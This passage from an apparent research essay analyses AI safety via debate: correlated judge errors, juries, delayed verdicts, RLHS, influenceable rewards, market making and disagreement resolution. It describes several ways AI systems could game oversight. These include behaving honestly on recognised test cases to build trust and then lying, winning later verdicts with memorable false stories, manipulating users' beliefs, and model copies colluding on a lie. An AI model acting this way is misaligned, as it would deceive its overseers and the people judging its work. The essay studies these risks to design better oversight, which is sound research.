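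Carry-over can turn a random error into a shared one. A judge who misreads one debate by chance may accept a false premise and apply it in the next twenty. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of panels of small AI judges, gives a formula that shows the cost, and it applies equally well to a series of verdicts from one person. If each of *K* verdicts has a probability *e* of being wrong, and the errors have an average correlation *c*, the variance of the share that are wrong is

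[*e*(1 − *e*) / *K*] × [1 + (*K* − 1)*c*]

With 100 independent verdicts and a 30% error rate, the share of wrong verdicts has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 between verdicts raises that to about 15 points, which makes the 100 verdicts only as informative as nine independent ones. Collecting thousands more correlated verdicts would barely reduce the standard deviation.

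This also weakens a safeguard in the safety case. Before the company uses a paper the agent wrote, a version of the agent debates the paper several times, and the paper has to pass every time. If a flawed paper has a 30% chance of passing each debate, and the results are independent, it will pass five in a row about once in 400 tries. But if the simulated judge holds a false belief that hides the flaw, the paper may pass all five.

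### Remedies and their costs

Rotating judges would reduce carry-over by giving beliefs more time to fade. Suppose each debate pushes a judge's belief 10 points in the same direction, and 80% of that push survives from one debate to the next. If five judges take turns, each retains about a third of the push by their next debate, and the long-run carry-over falls from 40 points to 4.9. The improvement would be smaller if fading slows over time. Rotation also means training five judges, each of whom learns less about the subject, and it can't remove false beliefs that all five picked up elsewhere.

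Developers could also mix in debates with known answers and tell judges how they did. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, feedback cut the success of a consistently wrong adviser from 48% to 21%. But when an adviser had been right in four conversations and then argued for a falsehood in the fifth, feedback raised its success from 38% to 67%. An AI system that could recognise the test cases might therefore be honest in them and use the trust it gained to lie in the others. Hiding which model is arguing would make this harder. Questions with known answers may also be easier than those developers need help with, so lessons from them might not transfer.

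Juries are another option. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Diversity matters because jurors who share a bias will vote for the same mistake, however many there are.

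Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI juries give this idea some support. In seven-member juries made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, jurors in the minority gave up a correct answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. In juries with mixed models and assigned personalities, they gave up incorrect answers more often than correct ones (27.8% against 11.1%). The experiment can't show whether the models or the personalities made the difference.

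An AI judge that starts each debate afresh carries nothing over from the last one, but any bias from its training is present in every debate. Adding more AI jurors does little to improve accuracy if they make the same mistakes. In one test in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a single copy of a small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, and five copies voting were right 48.2%. Combining different families of models didn't make their errors independent either. The best three-member jury in *SLMJury* beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points and cost three times as much to run.

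Human juries can share errors too if their members have seen the same debates. Choosing jurors with different debate histories and recording their votes before they talk should both help. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists related open questions, including whether discussion, more time to reflect, or giving confident judges more weight would improve training.

A judge's confidence is some guide to whether the verdict is right. In Carro and colleagues' study, human verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts, but only 28% of verdicts reached that level. Confidence could become a worse guide with repeated judging, because someone misled by several earlier debates may be very sure of a wrong answer. Giving that person's vote more weight would then make the error worse.

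If a developer discovers that a verdict was wrong, it can correct the judge's belief as well as the stored label. It should also re-examine the judge's later verdicts on related questions, which could be expensive if the error is found after months of work. The developer can't do this when nobody knows the right answer, which is the situation debate is meant for. Even a good correction may not remove all of the false belief's influence, and the correction's effect can fade, so it would be safer to also move the judge to an unrelated subject for a while.

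## Would a later verdict be more accurate?

A later verdict probably wouldn't be more accurate in general. It would be if judges kept true conclusions better than false ones, or if they learned something new while they waited. If both kinds of conclusion fade at the same rate, waiting mostly returns judges to what they believed before the debate. No published source appears to propose or test delayed verdicts for debate, so this answer is an inference from research on persuasion, memory and training.

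### When waiting would help

Suppose a judge rates their belief in the true answer from 0 to 100, and picks that answer if the rating is above 50. Let *p* be the prior belief, *b* the belief right after the debate and *r* the retention ratio. Then

later belief = *p* + *r* × (*b* − *p*)

The debate rightly moves Judge A from 40 to 65 and wrongly moves Judge B from 60 to 40.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
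|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 40 (wrong) | 60 (right) |
| Right after it | 65 (right) | 40 (wrong) |
| Later, if 36% of both shifts remains | 49 (wrong) | 52.8 (right) |
| Later, if 80% of true shifts and 20% of false ones remain | 60 (right) | 56 (right) |
| Later, if 20% of true shifts and 80% of false ones remain | 45 (wrong) | 44 (wrong) |

The 36% comes from the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). At that rate, waiting corrects one judge's verdict but makes the other's wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found 14% after five to ten months, which would put the two judges at 43.5 and 57.2, close to where they began.

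A judge who switched answers goes back to the first one if *r* is below (50 − *p*) / (*b* − *p*), which is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. If both judges kept 45% of their shifts, A would stay with the new answer, at 51.25, and B would return to the first, at 51. Both would be right despite equal retention, because the debate pushed A 15 points past the midpoint and B only 10.

But if retention is the same for everyone, that improvement doesn't require waiting. A developer who recorded both ratings could use the formula to calculate the later verdict on the day of the debate. Waiting would give the developer new information only if retention depends on whether the conclusion is true, which nobody has measured for AI persuasion, or if judges learn something in the meantime.

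### What a delay could undo

Debate is most useful when the judge starts out wrong, and those judges would lose the benefit if the belief change fades. Debates corrected 58 of the 324 judges studied by Carro and colleagues and misled 25 (calculated from the published results). If all the judges returned to their first answers, accuracy would fall from 58.6% to 48.5%. If half of each group did, it would fall to about 54%.

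A delay would raise accuracy only if more misled judges recovered than corrected judges lapsed. Even if all 25 misled judges recovered, lapses by 25 of the 58 corrected judges (43%) would cancel the benefit. In the main experiment, with 92 judges, the debates corrected 19 people and misled only 4, so the possible benefit of waiting would be even smaller. Thirteen of those 19 had begun with the wrong general belief about the subject, and if that belief came back, they could return to their original verdict too.

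Delaying the verdict does the least harm when the arguments did not improve accuracy, as happened with consultancy. In that experiment, the consultant corrected 16 of the 80 judges and misled 18, so if all the judges had returned to their first answers, two more would have been right.

Fading is less likely to reverse a correct verdict when the judge was unsure to begin with. Someone who starts at 48 and moves to 65 stays above 50 as long as at least 12% of the shift survives. Debate may also help these judges more. Those with low initial confidence gained about four percentage points more accuracy than the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

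### Learning the outcome

The existing proposal closest to a delayed verdict is in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), and it relies on new information. The paper studies chatbots that advise people on purchases and similar choices. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution may be delighted when a chatbot claims to have found one, and furious when the television arrives without it. If people rate the chatbot straight after the conversation, training rewards it for raising their hopes.

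Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show evaluators a predicted outcome before asking for a rating. A second AI model simulates the customer's decision and its result. This model doesn't see what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by distorting the prediction. The researchers argue that this protection holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

Researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. An AI model gave these ratings in place of human evaluators. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

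| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility is −1 for an item that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable item at the lowest price. The first ratings barely differ between the two chatbots, but the second ratings clearly show which one gave better advice.

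People gave both ratings in one sitting, so the improvement came from what they learned, not from the passage of time. A debate judge could also reach a better verdict by learning something new. For example, after a debate about whether a program contains a serious bug, running the program for a month might settle the question. The judge's new verdict would then be better no matter how much of the debate they had forgotten.

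Many of the questions for which developers want debate don't resolve like that. A subtle flaw in a safety argument may have no visible effect until it is too late to act on it. Simulation can't supply the missing evidence unless the model running it can already estimate the answer well. Some of what a judge hears during a month is also unreliable. Friends may repeat the old mistake, and other debates the judge has heard could affect the second verdict.

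### What debaters would learn to do

If developers used later verdicts as the training reward, they would reward whatever stays in the judge's mind, which would include both sound evidence that the judge had understood and material that was merely memorable.

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) measured how large the difference can be. According to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, 984 people made guesses about three products. They received a statistic summarising many reviews for one product, a story (a single review with some context) for another, and nothing for the third. They stated their beliefs immediately and again a day later. The paper reports that the average effect of a statistic faded by 73% over the day, compared with 32% for a story.

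Suppose a debater can use a statistic that moves the judge 20 points or a story that moves them 12. The statistic works better if the judge decides immediately. A day later, 5.4 points of the statistic's effect would remain, compared with 8.2 points of the story's. A debater rewarded for the later verdict should therefore tell the story, even though a story about a single review is usually much weaker evidence than a statistic summarizing many.

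An opponent who exposes a false story may not fully undo its effect. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports online experiments in which people had a financial incentive to answer accurately. False stories still had a substantial effect on their beliefs afterward, while false numbers had little or none. A dishonest debater could therefore lose the initial verdict and still win some later ones. Honest debaters can tell vivid stories too, but then the outcome depends partly on who has the better story.

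*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem of training AI systems on human evaluations that the systems can influence. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he did, he would come to believe them and want more. If the system's reward depends on Bob's final judgement of its behaviour, its best strategy is to make him a believer. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of reward as "carte blanche" for influence.

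Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary training on human feedback to be similar, because people evaluate an output after it has had a chance to influence them. An immediate verdict therefore has the same weakness. A delay changes which kinds of influence are rewarded. They find that when a system is trained to plan further ahead, more ways of influencing people become possible and worthwhile, but some short-lived tricks stop being worthwhile. For instance, a recommender system that considers only the next click may show clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because users lose trust. No planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

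By the same reasoning, later verdicts should discourage bluffs that the judge would see through by the next morning, but encourage misleading anecdotes that the judge would still remember a month later, or advice to distrust the sources that would expose them.

### A second verdict as a check

Delaying the verdict also has practical problems. After a month, a judge may remember the conclusion but not the evidence that justified it. Some judges won't come back. In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, 31% of participants didn't return, although paid staff should be easier to reach than survey volunteers.

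Waiting a month for each batch of verdicts would also slow training. Elasky and colleagues point out that developers usually collect human labels separately from training, which causes delays and can leave the labels "off-policy", meaning they describe the behaviour of an older version of the model. A month's wait would make both problems worse. If the model needed fresh verdicts before every update, it could be updated only about twelve times a year.

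Most of these drawbacks would be smaller if the developer left the second verdict out of the reward. The developer would train on immediate verdicts and ask some judges again a month later. If any of them had changed their minds on a question, it would go to other judges or to an expert. Training could continue in the meantime, and debaters would gain nothing directly from memorable falsehoods. There would still be some indirect pressure toward such falsehoods if the developer kept adjusting the training until verdicts looked stable.

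A changed verdict would be hard to interpret, though. With 36% retention, both A and B change their minds, and their answers don't show that A was right the first time and B the second. At most, the change is a reason to look at the question again.

An unchanged verdict could be even more misleading. If beliefs only drift back towards where they started, only judges who switched answers during the debate will change their minds later, so a test of stability over time would approve everyone who never switched. But in Carro and colleagues' results, 70% of the 83 judges who switched were right after the debate, compared with 55% of the 241 who kept their first answer. The test would therefore send many verdicts from the more accurate group back for review, and would pass 109 wrong verdicts from judges who never switched.

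Judges could reread the transcript before answering again, which would remind them of forgotten evidence and make it harder for a debater to win with one memorable detail. But rereading would also expose them to the same persuasive falsehoods, so any benefit from forgetting those would be lost. They would also already have an opinion when they reread it. A new judge could read the same transcript on the day of the debate, without that opinion or the delay. Carro and colleagues' majority votes, which were more accurate than single verdicts, work in a similar way.

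### Testing a belief with more arguments

A developer can also test whether a belief is stable by looking for an argument that would change it. This test already determines when the debate about Alaska and Bali stops. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) extends the test to every argument an AI system can find.

The scheme uses two models and a human judge.

1. The first model predicts what the judge will believe at the end of the process.
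2. The second model writes the argument that would move the judge furthest from that prediction.
3. The first model takes the argument into account and predicts again.
4. The models repeat this until the prediction stops changing.

After training, the developer keeps the first model and discards the second. Hubinger compares the prediction to a price in a betting market. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the judge ends up answering yes, and a trader knows an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 70%. The trader can buy shares at 40 cents and then present the argument, which makes each share worth 70 cents on average. If the price doesn't change while traders look for arguments like this, there are presumably none left to find.

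The second model must optimize only for its current move. Otherwise it could release information in small pieces and collect a reward for each one. Hubinger considers this restriction an advantage, because a model that doesn't plan ahead should also be less likely to deceive its developers over the long run.

A stable prediction can still be wrong. Commenters on the post suggest that an argument might persuade the judge to stop reading, so later arguments would have no effect. They also doubt that the process always settles, because for every answer there may be an argument that would change the judge's mind. Hubinger replies that a good counterargument should usually exist, but concedes that some false arguments may convince people more than any true ones, even after people have heard every objection.

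One commenter asks how a model would handle a question that takes people much longer to think through than any in its training. The example is an educated person in 1690 wondering whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about that for centuries, so a model that stopped after a fixed number of arguments might only be predicting the prejudices of the time. Hubinger would instead stop when the prediction settles, but says nobody can tell in advance how a model would handle questions that take longer to settle than those it trained on.

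Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version without a human judge. One copy of a language model stated a probability and its reasons, and another copy tried to change it. The exchange ended once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgements. Across 16 models and five tests of factual knowledge, common sense and ethics, the final answers were more accurate than the first ones in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test, and less accurate in 22. The average gain was 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models, but mostly under 3 for the GPT and Llama models.

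These results show that models can improve their answers when challenged, but they give little evidence about whether a stable belief is likely to be true. The stopping rule accepts probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6, even though they fall on both sides of the 0.5 threshold for a verdict. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies were acting in good faith, but oversight has to work when one of them isn't.

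### Narrowing the disagreement

Another approach is to give the judge less to decide. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, start with two AI experts that have independently reached different answers. The experts look for the premise, step or sub-question on which they differ (the crux) instead of defending their answers. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI judge reads the exchange and decides.

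Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the two experts was right. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over three sets of questions and two weak judges. "Separate arguments" means the judge read a case from each expert, with no exchange between the experts. The last column shows how often the more accurate expert had been right before any discussion.

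| Experts | Separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of experts, judge and questions. But with the first pair of experts, the judge did better by reading two separate arguments. On average, always accepting the better expert's original answer would have beaten all three methods, although a developer may not know which expert is better.

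The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their shared answer in 605 out of 607. The judge's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the experts'. When the experts agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught it. Stronger judges gained nothing from the method and did about three points better with debate.

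The method also assumes that the experts are honestly trying to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it protects against deceptive ones. Two copies of a model with the same hidden aim could agree on a lie, whereas in an adversarial debate at least one side has a reason to object.

Identifying the crux could still be useful in an ordinary debate, particularly if someone will return to the verdict later. The judge could record the one point that decided the matter and where to check it. In the debate about supersonic flight, that point might be whether an airliner carried passengers faster than sound in the 1970s. A judge could look that up again a month later without remembering anything else the debaters wrote.
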